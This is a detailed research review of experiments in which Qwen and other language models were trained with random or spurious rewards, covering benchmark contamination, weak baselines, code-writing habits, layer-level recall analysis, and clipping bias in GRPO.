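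Shao and colleagues suggest that the newer questions are further from what Qwen learned in pre-training, so spurious rewards have less existing ability to draw out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* instead points to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the older tests. The AIME scores cannot show which explanation is right, because a gain of 10.2 points on such a short exam is only about three more correct answers. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat a gain on MATH-500 as a gain in mathematics generally.

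### The same rewards on other models

The team repeated the experiment on eight more models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B, the general model without the extra mathematics training, started at 41.6 per cent on MATH-500 and gained between 13.2 and 34.4 points, depending on the training signal. OLMo2-7B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, started at 9.0 per cent. It gained 15.5 points with ground-truth rewards but did not really improve with any of the others. Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8 per cent and gained about 7 points with either ground-truth or majority-vote rewards. The other rewards barely changed its score or lowered it, by as much as 11.5 points.

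GRPO evidently worked on OLMo2 and Llama, since both improved with correct rewards, but they did not improve with uninformative ones. Within the Qwen family, smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards. Shao and colleagues conjecture that larger models retain more from pre-training that such rewards can bring out. *Checking the Checkers* notes that later experiments found gains from uninformative rewards on some models outside the Qwen family too.

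The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. Mao and colleagues describe later experiments in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when it trained on mathematics questions. When it trained on prompts from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, its MATH score barely rose and its AMC score fell.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, hardly improved with random, format or even ground-truth rewards. Shao's group think the earlier training had already produced the easy improvements. The large gains occurred in Qwen models that had not yet had that training.

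This matters for other research because many teams had tested new rewards only on Qwen. Shao and colleagues reran two such methods on their full set of models. The first, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the test questions without their answers. The trainer rewards agreement with the majority answer and updates that answer as the model changes. The second, from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), trains the model repeatedly on one question with a known answer. Training on that single question raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 26.0 points. Both methods consistently improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not help the other families.

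The failures of one-example training are weaker evidence than they look. Shao's group used the same question for every model, although the method's developers advise that different models may need different questions. The group also left out a term that rewards varied output. Their version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8 per cent, while the developers' released checkpoint scored 71.2 per cent in the same evaluation. If changes in the set-up can lower the score by 16 points on a model that responds to the method, they could hide a modest gain on one that responds less.

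### Writing Python without running it

To explain why the model families differed, Shao and colleagues looked for behaviours that the models already had before RLVR. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0 per cent of its MATH-500 answers. It had no means of running the code and predicted the output instead. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning, and found nothing comparable in OLMo2-7B.

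When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program based on the distance formula and predicted that it would output 10.816653826391969, which is correct to the last digit. It then worked out the exact form, 3√13. Its predictions were sometimes wrong. When asked to write 999 in base six, it wrote a program for repeated division and predicted an output of 4323 instead of the correct 4343.

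The habit depended on the question's wording. When the team rephrased the base-six question as a story about counting 999 objects with only the digits 0 to 5, the model solved it correctly in words, without code. They conjecture that Qwen's pre-training data included many mathematics solutions with code, and that similar questions bring out the same style. They give few examples, and the conjecture can't be checked directly because Qwen's training data is unpublished.

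Code went with better answers. Of the 500 answers before training, 325 contained code and 60.9 per cent of those were correct. For the 175 without code, the figure was 28.0 per cent. Together these give the model's starting score:

$$0.65\times 60.9+0.35\times 28.0\approx 49.4$$

The paper's table gives 35.0 per cent instead of 28.0 for answers without code. This is probably an error, because it would make the overall score 51.8. The figure may have been copied from the share of answers without code, which is also 35.0 per cent. For the three other models in the table, the same calculation gives their starting scores.

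With random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose gradually to 95.6 per cent. If code and non-code answers had each stayed as accurate as before, the new score would have been

$$0.956\times 60.9+0.044\times 28.0\approx 59.5$$

That is a gain of about 10 points, roughly half the model's actual gain of 21.4. The estimate is crude because it assumes that code works equally well on the questions where the model had not been using it, and those questions may be harder. Even so, switching to code does not explain the whole effect, and the model must also have become more accurate in at least one of the two styles.

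Shao and colleagues divided up the gain differently, by comparing how the model answered each question before and after training. For the 7B model, questions answered in words before training and with code afterwards contributed 58.3 per cent of the net increase in correct answers, averaged over the rewards. Questions answered in words both times contributed 21.4 per cent, those answered with code both times 11.6 per cent, and those that went from code to words 8.6 per cent. For the 1.5B model, questions that switched to code contributed 78.7 per cent. The shares for questions that switched include any improvement that would have happened without the switch.

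With ground-truth rewards, code use rose sharply at first and then declined. By step 150 only 47 per cent of answers contained code, fewer than before training, yet the model scored 78.2 per cent. The format-reward model used more code at that point, in 93 per cent of its answers, but scored lower, at 71.4 per cent. Shao's group interpret the decline in code use under ground-truth rewards as a sign that the model was learning something real, because its accuracy when it answered in plain language was improving.

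General Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, improved by writing less code. Before training, it wrote code in 92.2 per cent of its answers, but only 39.9 per cent of those were correct, compared with 61.5 per cent of its answers in words. Averaged over the rewards that changed its style, 93.9 per cent of its gain came from questions on which it stopped using code. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version of OLMo2 trained on worked responses, used code in 98 per cent of its answers, and only 21.0 per cent of those were correct. Its answers in words were correct 40.0 per cent of the time, but there were only ten of them. The Llama models never used code. On this account, training that strengthens a model's existing habit helps only if that habit tends to produce correct answers.

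### Forcing code and forbidding it

To test whether code improved accuracy or was only correlated with it, the team changed the amount of code by forcing each answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent, a gain of 15.0 points, compared with 21.4 from training on random rewards. The 1.5B version rose from 36.2 to 60.4 per cent. The same sentence lowered the general Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6 to 22.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2.

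They also trained models with a reward for any answer containing the word "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was using code in more than 99 per cent of its answers. Both Qwen2.5-Math models improved at least as much as they had with the forced sentence, while other models improved little.

In the reverse test, the team rewarded a rollout only if it met the original condition and did not contain the word "python". With this restriction, the format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the code explanation predicts. But the incorrect-label reward raised the model's MATH-500 score by as much as before, and lost only part of its effect on AMC and AIME. Ground-truth rewards also still worked. Code is therefore enough to produce a large gain in this model, but the model can also make a large gain without it, even when the labels are wrong.

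The ban helped models that wrote code badly. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse with the format and incorrect-label rewards alone, but gained 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively with the ban added. Neither reward contained information about the right answer, so discouraging the model from writing code was apparently enough to raise its scores.

Training can also change how often a model repeats itself. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* found that up to about 20 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 responses, and 40 per cent of the 1.5B version's, ended in repeated text, which can prevent the model from reaching a final answer. For Llama3.2-3B-Instruct the rate was about 2 per cent. Shao and colleagues rewarded any rollout in which no string appeared more than ten times. This reward improved both Qwen2.5-Math models' scores on MATH-500 and AMC, but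 did little or nothing for the other models.

The researchers also noticed that answers with code tended not to be repetitive. Code may therefore appear to help partly because the model finishes its answer. That would help explain why the forced opening sentence raised the 7B model to 64.4 per cent, above the 60.9 per cent it had scored on its own code answers.

### Placeholder text as a prompt

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved when the team changed only the text around the question. They compared Qwen's default prompt with a bare "Math Problem:" label, prompts from two other research projects (SimpleRL-Zoo and Sober Reasoning), and a passage of "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler text.

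| Prompt | MATH-500 score (%) | Answers in a readable format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen default | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| Sober Reasoning | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| Placeholder Latin | 68.8 | 84.1 |

The placeholder text did best, scoring 19.4 points above the default and only 2 points below the final score with random rewards. Shao's group called it a "spurious prompt" in a blog post and wondered whether the effect was a feature or a bug. Not every meaningless prompt helps, and the group chose to report one that did.

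Better formatting explains only part of the improvement in scores. The placeholder text raised the share of readable answers by about 5 points and the score by 19. The Sober Reasoning prompt, which spells out the required format, produced the most readable answers but not the highest score.

A relevant prompt can raise scores even more. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* put its single training question, with a worked solution, in front of each test question. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 51.0 to 75.4 per cent without changing the model's parameters. Training on that question with RLVR still worked better than placing it in the prompt.

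The size of the headline gain depends heavily on the starting prompt. Shao and colleagues also trained the model with each of the prompts, and found that runs with the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts ended at similar scores. A model that ends at 70.8 per cent has gained 21.4 points if it began at 49.4, but only 7.6 if it began at 63.2. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu pursued this kind of objection by comparing the starting scores in several RLVR papers, including Shao and colleagues', with official results. The default prompt was a reasonable choice, since Qwen's developers supplied it, but it left unusually large room for improvement.

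### From the June paper to the 2026 revision

In the June 2025 version, Shao and colleagues proposed that RLVR brought out reasoning the model had learned in pre-training, and left the exact mechanism to future work. They also analysed clipping, but presented it as a hypothesis. In the February 2026 revision, they presented clipping as the explanation and code reasoning as a case study of what clipping can amplify. The main figures stayed the same.

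The June abstract included a warning that large gains on Qwen were easy to get with spurious rewards. The revised abstract is blunter about capability, adding that gains from random rewards can be large and still "not reflect genuine capability improvements". The experiments support this for much of the gain, since a forced sentence or a block of Latin achieved most of it without changing the model. They do not show that the same is true of the rest.

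The results also don't show a general limit on reinforcement learning. The June paper's claim covers only training at the scale of open-source projects. In the Interconnects article, co-author Nathan Lambert expected much larger runs to teach new behaviour, not just bring out behaviour the model already had. He guessed that OpenAI had spent 1 to 3 per cent of its computing on post-training for its reasoning model o1, and 10 to 30 per cent for the later o3.

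In the version presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Shao and colleagues recommended testing new methods on several model families and including spurious rewards as a control. If a new reward raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 20 points, and rewards assigned by coin toss do the same under identical settings, there is no reason to credit the new reward for the gain.

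## June 2025 to 2026: weak baselines and memorised test questions

### A starting score 15 points too low

Shao and colleagues measured their 21.4-point gain from a starting score of 49.4 per cent on MATH-500. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, had already tested the same untrained model on the same 500 questions. They tuned the settings to the model, averaged three runs, and got 64.3 per cent. Against that baseline, the random-reward model's final score of 70.8 per cent is a gain of 6.5 points.

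Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who also worked on Hochlehnert's study, made this kind of comparison for seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. These included *Spurious Rewards*, the paper on training with a single example, and three papers that reward a model for its own confidence. In most of the seven, the starting scores were well below Qwen's official figures or Hochlehnert's. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in a better test. The likely causes were an unsuitable prompt, a program that failed to find the answer in the model's output, a poor choice of sampling temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks tokens), or too low a limit on answer length.

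Part of their comparison is uneven because Qwen's official figures come from prompts with a few worked examples, while some of the trained models answered without any. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this, but think a method advertised as improving reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt.

### Would a better test raise every score?

When the three posted their comparison on an online forum, a reader pointed out that they had compared trained models in one test set-up with untrained models in another. If the better set-up added 15 points to every model, the gain from training would be unchanged. The three agreed that both models should go through the same test, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained checkpoints had not been released. They defended the narrower point that if different settings can raise a model's accuracy without training, a similar rise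 after training is not in itself evidence of better reasoning. The reader concluded that the papers contained too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were wrong.

The available figures suggest that Hochlehnert's set-up would not raise trained models' scores by as much as the untrained model's. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other teams had trained with rewards for correct answers. They scored between 76.5 and 79.4 per cent, compared with 64.3 for the untrained model. Shao's ground-truth model scored 78.5 in Shao's set-up. Models trained with correct rewards therefore score about the same in both set-ups, while the untrained model's score differs by 15 points. The training recipes were not identical, so this is only a rough check. But adding 15 points to the score of Shao's ground-truth model would take it to about 93 per cent, far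 above the 82.9 that Hochlehnert measured for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version.

This is consistent with Shao's prompt experiments, where runs that began at very different scores ended close together. A better set-up seems to mainly help the untrained model. Hochlehnert also found that reinforcement learning with correct rewards adds 12 to 15 points on this model when the test stays the same.

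Much of the difference in starting scores comes from the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. A base model has not been trained on conversations in this format. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a group led from Fudan University tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without its official template, always taking the most probable next token. The model scored 50.6 per cent with the template and 72.2 per cent without it. The instruction-tuned version, which had seen the template in training, scored 82.2 per cent with it and 83.6 per cent without it.

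The results of *Spurious Rewards* depend considerably on the baseline. The table gives each final score and its difference, in percentage points, from each of three measurements of the same untrained model.

| Reward | Final score (%) | From 49.4 (Shao) | From 64.3 (Hochlehnert) | From 72.2 (no template) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.5 | +29.1 | +14.2 | +6.3 |
| Majority vote | 76.5 | +27.1 | +12.2 | +4.3 |
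| Incorrect label | 73.5 | +24.1 | +9.2 | +1.3 |
| Random | 70.8 | +21.4 | +6.5 | −1.4 |
| Format | 63.2 | +13.8 | −1.1 | −9.0 |

The last column is the least favourable to random rewards, because 72.2 was the best result from the four settings that the Fudan group tried. Sampling 16 answers per question without the template gave an average of 68.5. Even so, deleting the template would have given most or all of the benefit of random rewards on MATH-500.

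This objection implies that the model gained less than it seemed to, but it doesn't explain why random rewards helped at all. Shao and colleagues used the same prompt before and after training, and rewards assigned by coin toss still raised the score, even though they contain no information about templates or correct answers.

### Finishing questions from memory

Qwen's score without the template may itself overstate its ability, because the model has probably seen many of the test questions. The Fudan group checked this by cutting off the end of each question and letting the model continue. One MATH-500 problem is to count the whole numbers n above 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. The group gave the models only the first 40 per cent, which stops before 2²⁴ appears. Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing words exactly and went on to the right answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B produced a different question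 about divisors.

The table's figures come from *Reasoning or Memorization?* and give the percentage of questions that each model completed word for word when given the first 60 per cent of the text. MinervaMath is a set of 272 quantitative problems. The version of LiveMathBench used here dates from May 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base | Llama3.1-8B |
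|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 43.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 48.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Skill at mathematics cannot explain these completions, since nobody can deduce the exact wording of a question from its opening. Given only the first 60 per cent of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6 per cent of MATH-500 questions, but to only 2 per cent of those in LiveMathBench. The evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data is about as strong as it can be without access to the data.

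A low completion rate is weaker evidence that the test questions were absent from the training data, because later training can evidently stop a model from completing questions it has memorised. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6 per cent of the MATH-500 questions, while the post-trained Qwen3-14B completed 7.4 per cent.

A model can also memorise a question without memorising its answer. Given 80 per cent of each AIME 2024 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 17 of the 30 exactly, but it answered only four correctly, even when given the full text. Contamination could therefore explain much more of the gain on MATH-500 than on AIME 2024.

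The chat template also suppresses recall. It cut accuracy on questions shortened to 60 per cent of their length from 53.6 to 20.2 per cent, a much steeper relative drop than on complete questions. Training that weakens the template's effect could both restore memorised answers and improve ordinary problem-solving, so a rise in MATH-500 scores does not show how much each contributed.

### Arithmetic that no model has seen

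To separate memory from ability, the Fudan group generated new problems, which they called RandomCalculation. They started with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To build an expression with i steps, their program picks a shorter expression with j steps and another with i − 1 − j, then joins them with a random choice of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. They made 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

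$$45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\right)+81^2\approx 8586.000365$$

A model rarely gets every decimal right, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost always be zero. The group instead rewarded closeness. For an answer a and a true value b,

$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right)$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, an answer of 8586 earns almost the full reward, although the model could reach it by ignoring the awkward middle term. An answer of 8585 earns about 0.5.

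The group ran separate experiments on five-step and ten-step problems, each time training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and testing it on the other 300. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports steady improvement with the correct reward. The model's average reward eventually passed its best from 16 attempts before training, so training had done more than make its existing good answers more frequent. Training was unstable in the two plotted runs with random rewards. Five-step problems showed small, unreliable gains, which the group attributes to learning the format, and these faded on ten-step problems. The inverted reward, which is high when the correct reward is low, quickly ruined performance.

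The group concludes from this that mathematical ability does not explain why Qwen benefited from random rewards, because if it did, Qwen should also benefit on clean problems.

That inference is unsound because RandomCalculation is a different kind of task from MATH-500, as well as a newer one. MATH-500 problems require the model to choose a method, usually with manageable numbers, whereas RandomCalculation requires only long, error-prone arithmetic. Random rewards might strengthen habits such as writing out a solution as a program or finishing with a clear answer, but those habits help less with RandomCalculation. The group also trained directly on RandomCalculation, while Shao trained on a broad collection of mathematics questions.

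The group found that, before training, Qwen gave the digits of its answers high probabilities on MATH-500, while about 0.5 was typical on ten-step arithmetic. They take the high probabilities as a sign of memorisation, but a model is also confident on questions that are easy for it. They also found that the model's answers before and after training shared more wording on MATH-500 than on RandomCalculation. This was true under correct rewards as well (0.56 against 0.19 for ten-step problems, on a scale where 1 means identical text), so it may have more to do with the two kinds of question than with random rewards.

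The RandomCalculation results show that random rewards are not a general substitute for correct ones. They don't settle whether random rewards help with new problems that the model can already solve some of the time, and experiments in autumn 2026 did find gains on freshly generated problems.

### Looking for recall inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memory inside the model instead. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on spurious rewards, using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For an answer of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, following a question X, it is

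$$\mathrm{PPL}(Y\mid X)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid X,y_{<t})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If it gives each one 0.25, the perplexity is 4.

Yan and colleagues measured perplexity at steps 0, 50, 100 and 150 of training with incorrect labels rather than random rewards. For Qwen on MATH-500, the perplexity of the answers fell while that of the full text, including the question, rose. For Llama and OLMo, both rose. They call the Qwen pattern the perplexity paradox, and think training had built a shortcut from a familiar question to its stored answer while somewhat weakening the model's general grasp of text. But only the fall in answer perplexity was specific to Qwen, and a model that had become better at solving the questions might show that too.

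The team next copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, to find where in the network the change took place. They measured how much of the improved accuracy this recovered. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 28 layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Copying activity from feed-forward blocks recovered more accuracy than copying it from attention blocks. Recovery stayed high up to layer 20, then dropped sharply at layer 21. In Llama, recovery was very low at every layer.

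Yan and colleagues infer that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of an answer and that layers from 21 onwards adapt to that signal. The copying experiment alone cannot single out layers 18 to 20, because earlier layers also recovered much of the accuracy. As further evidence, they compared questions that the model got right only after training with questions it had always got right. The model's internal processing of the two groups differed most at layers 18 to 20, and a simple classifier distinguished them best at layer 20. But the groups also differ in difficulty, since the model used to get one of them wrong.

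A more direct test undid the training in selected layers. On the MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, the trained model scored 98 per cent. Restoring the original feed-forward weights in layers 18 to 20 lowered this to 86 per cent, while restoring only layers 21 and 22 lowered it to 92. The untrained model scored 78 per cent on this set, so restoring just three layers removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added. That 78 per cent is odd, however, because the questions were chosen as ones the untrained model had got wrong. Different test conditions or luck in sampling must account for many of the apparent changes.

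In the reverse test, the team kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 and restored the original weights everywhere else. On the corresponding MinervaMath questions, this model scored 46 per cent, compared with 50 for the untrained model and 88 for the fully trained one. These layers therefore contribute to the gain but do not produce it alone.

Yan and colleagues also amplified or suppressed individual neurons while the model was answering. In each layer they chose the ten neurons that were most active and most closely associated with the tokens of the correct answer. At layer 18, suppressing them lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on the tests they regard as contaminated, and amplifying them raised it by 4.4. The changes had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench. The effects are small, and because the neurons were chosen for their association with the correct answer, amplifying them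 could raise accuracy whether or not the model had memorised it.

A later version of the intervention acted only when a detector at layer 19 classified a question as likely to trigger recall. It acted on 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that had changed from wrong to right, and 19 of the 128 became wrong again. The detector never fired on the new questions in AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, so the unchanged scores there don't show whether suppressing these neurons would be harmless.

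The largest weakness is how Yan and colleagues define memorisation. They treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a question the model had learned to solve would also fit that definition. LiveMathBench also has questions that went from wrong to right, and the same ones tended to improve whichever reward the team used. For this benchmark, the team attributes the improvement to better formatting and existing ability. They also count MinervaMath as contaminated, though Qwen could complete almost none of its questions in the Fudan group's test.

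The pattern varies within the Qwen family. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, restoring layers 18 to 20 cut correct answers from 15 to 1 on a set of 38 questions. Qwen3-8B also seems to have memorised test questions, but when the team copied activity between its trained and untrained versions, the result looked more like Llama's. The experiments make it likely that recall contributes to Qwen2.5's gains on MATH-500, but they don't measure how much.

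### Gains on tasks without contamination

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argue that contamination isn't necessary at all. In their view, what matters is whether the model can already do the task, which they call model-task alignment and measure by pass@k before training. If a model produces n answers to a question and c are correct, they estimate its pass@k as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

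and average over questions. With 2 correct answers out of 16, for instance, the chance that a random choice of 4 includes a correct one is 45 per cent.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DAPO, using mathematics questions for the mathematics tests and logic puzzles for the logic tests. One of the logic tests was KOR-Bench, whose problems depend as little as possible on prior knowledge. When Wu's team repeated the partial-question test on its Operation and Puzzle sections, neither model completed any question. Both models still had a high pass@k on Operation and another section, Counterfactual. The table gives accuracy in per cent before training, after training with random rewards and after training with correct rewards.

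| Test | Qwen: before | Qwen: random | Qwen: correct | Llama: before | Llama: random | Llama: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| KOR-Bench Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| KOR-Bench Counterfactual | 17.2 | 30.8 | 79.6 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 88.8 |
| KOR-Bench Logic | 8.0 | 6.8 | 46.4 | 28.8 | 23.6 | 34.4 |
| KOR-Bench Cipher | 4.8 | 3.6 | 20.4 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
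| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 | 38.6 | 32.1 | 49.1 |
| SynLogic (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | 10.2 | 42.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 21.0 |

In the Operation results, Qwen gained 26.4 points from random rewards on questions it had apparently never seen, and Llama gained 8.8. These results are important because neither contamination nor a peculiarity of Qwen can explain both gains. Chen and colleagues also report gains on a distilled Llama model, which was trained on a stronger model's answers.

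Other surprising methods showed much the same pattern. In Wu's experiments, test-time reinforcement learning raised Llama's score on Operation from 60.4 to 83.6 per cent but left its SynLogic score at 0.8. Training Qwen only on its wrong answers, by making them less probable, brought its MATH-500 score to 68.7 per cent, close to the 71.0 from ordinary training, but produced no gain on SynLogic.

The baseline objection applies to this study too. Qwen2.5-7B starts at 40.8 per cent on MATH-500, almost the same as the Fudan group measured with the chat template. Without the template they got 67.6, well above the 57.5 that Qwen reached with random rewards. Formatting may also matter on Operation. A reward for format alone raised Llama's score there by 8.4 points, nearly as much as the random reward did. For Qwen, though, the format reward added only 10.0 points, compared with 26.4 for the random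 reward.

Alignment also predicts the results imperfectly. SynLogic counts as a poorly aligned task, yet Qwen gained 8.7 points on it from random rewards. Llama gained almost nothing on Counterfactual despite a high pass@k, perhaps because it already scored 86.4 per cent. Memorised answers also raise pass@k, so a high value on MATH-500 could reflect either memory or skill. Wu and colleagues do show that random rewards can raise scores without contamination, but their results don't rule out that contamination adds to the effect where it exists.

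### Controls for testing a reward

To guard against most of these problems, a team testing a new reward should first try the untrained model with several prompts, including one without a chat template, and allow enough room for complete answers. It should then test the trained model under the same conditions. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing only the sampling temperature shifted scores by up to 15 points, and that running the same model on different computers shifted AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their checkpoints and the individual answers behind each score so that others can repeat the comparison.

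Some of the test questions should be newer than the model but similar to the older ones in style and difficulty. Models trained with correct rewards need this check as much as those trained with random ones. In Hochlehnert's tests, the three trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 22.7 to 30.7 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7 before training. On AIME 2025 they scored 7.8 to 10.7 per cent, compared with 8.7 before training. Each exam has only 30 questions, so a team would need other new tests as well.

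Testing several model families is also necessary, but it is not enough if every model is already good at the task. At least one model should have a low pass@k on the task, because Wu and colleagues found that when pass@k was low, correct rewards usually still worked but most substitute rewards failed.

The random-reward control that Shao and colleagues recommend, run with the same clipping and other settings as the main run, allows a comparison that does not depend on the starting score. Their model trained with ground-truth rewards finished 7.7 points above the random-reward model on MATH-500, whether the untrained model's true score was 49.4, 64.3 or 72.2. This difference is a better estimate of what the correct answers contributed than the reported gain of 29.1 points over the untrained model.

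Finally, the team has to repeat the training with several seeds, both with the real reward and with the random one. It also has to repeat the evaluation with several seeds. For small tests such as AIME, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation runs and reporting the spread alongside the average.

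## June 2025 to early 2026: how a reward without information can still change a model

Weak baselines and memorised test questions do not explain how random rewards can change a model's behaviour. Shao and colleagues suggested in June 2025 that clipping was responsible. Two other groups then examined this idea, and by early 2026 the results conflicted.

### Why the average update is zero

For each rollout y to a question x, the algorithm moves the parameters θ in the direction that makes y more probable, multiplied by the advantage A. That direction is the gradient of log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y. A random reward does not depend on the rollout, and neither does the resulting advantage, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

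$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

Both averages on the right are zero, and one would be enough. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the advantages in a group add up to zero. Every rollout has the same chance of a reward, so they all have the same average advantage, which must then be zero. This is true of a biased coin as well as a fair one. The average gradient is zero because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1:

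$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues give a shorter argument in their 2025 blog post *Heuristics Considered Harmful*. If rewards are random, every model earns the same reward on average, so no change to the parameters can increase it.

The average stays at zero when the trainer makes several unclipped updates from one batch, if a rollout's coin toss has not influenced the parameters before that rollout is used. In Shao's set-up, each rollout is used in only one of the eight updates, so the condition holds if all the rollouts for a question are in the same update.

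The average gradient is zero only if the rollouts are sampled from exactly the probabilities that the trainer is updating. Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, proved that adding a positive constant to every advantage then makes the model more confident. Random rewards normally add no such constant, but some trainers accidentally add one by counting an overlong answer as zero in the group's mean and then leaving it out of the update, which makes the remaining advantages positive on average. Wang et al. demonstrated the effect with correctness rewards, but the same arithmetic would apply to random rewards.

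### Why a single run still moves

Individual updates can change the model even when they average to zero. With a fair coin and 16 rollouts, the algorithm typically makes about eight answers more probable at the expense of the other eight, then repeats this with new tosses for the next question. The parameters therefore take a random walk in a direction that depends on the seed. If the updates are independent and equally large, the distance from the start grows with the square root of their number. Shao's runs had 2,400 updates in 300 training steps, so a pure random walk would move the parameters about 49 times the length of one update, compared with 2,400 times if every update pointed the same way.

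Even averaged over many seeds, the model's behaviour can change while the average parameter stays the same. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a random push moves the gap between their logits up or down by 1 with equal chance. The likelier token's probability becomes 0.96 or 0.77. These average 0.86, so the model has become less confident on average although the average push was zero. This effect depends on the square of the push, so it is tiny in any one update. Test accuracy is not linear in the parameters either, so the zero-gradient argument does not guarantee that the average score stays flat over a long run.

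### The clipping bias

Clipping upsets the balance because it removes some pushes and leaves others. Take a token whose probability has risen so far since the model wrote the batch that the ratio ρ exceeds 1 + ε. GRPO now ignores it in rollouts with a positive advantage but still counts it in rollouts with a negative one, so the average push is downwards. If ρ has fallen below 1 − ε, GRPO ignores the negative advantages instead and the average push is upwards. Between the limits both kinds count, and they cancel. Shao and colleagues write the average gradient as

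$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta J]=\mu\;\mathbb{E}\begin{cases}+\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if }\rho<1-\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{if }1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le1+\varepsilon\\ -\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if }\rho>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

where μ is the probability of a positive advantage times the average size of a positive advantage, about 0.48 for a fair coin and 16 rollouts. (An intermediate formula in the June paper has one inequality the wrong way round, but the final result is correct.)

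By itself this only pulls probabilities back towards their values at the start of the batch. The argument that it strengthens existing habits depends on the limits being proportional to the token's probability. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.85 has a ceiling of 1.02, so a chance run of rewards can raise it without ever hitting the limit. A token with probability 0.02 has a ceiling of 0.024. Rare tokens also move further in relative terms. Raising a token's logit by 0.3 multiplies a probability of 0.02 by 1.34, well past the limit of 1.2, but multiplies 0.85 by only 1.04.

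However, the floor protects rare tokens in the same way. The token at 0.02 reaches its floor at 0.016, and below that the average push is back up. The net effect on rare tokens therefore depends on whether the ceiling limits their growth more than the floor limits their decline.

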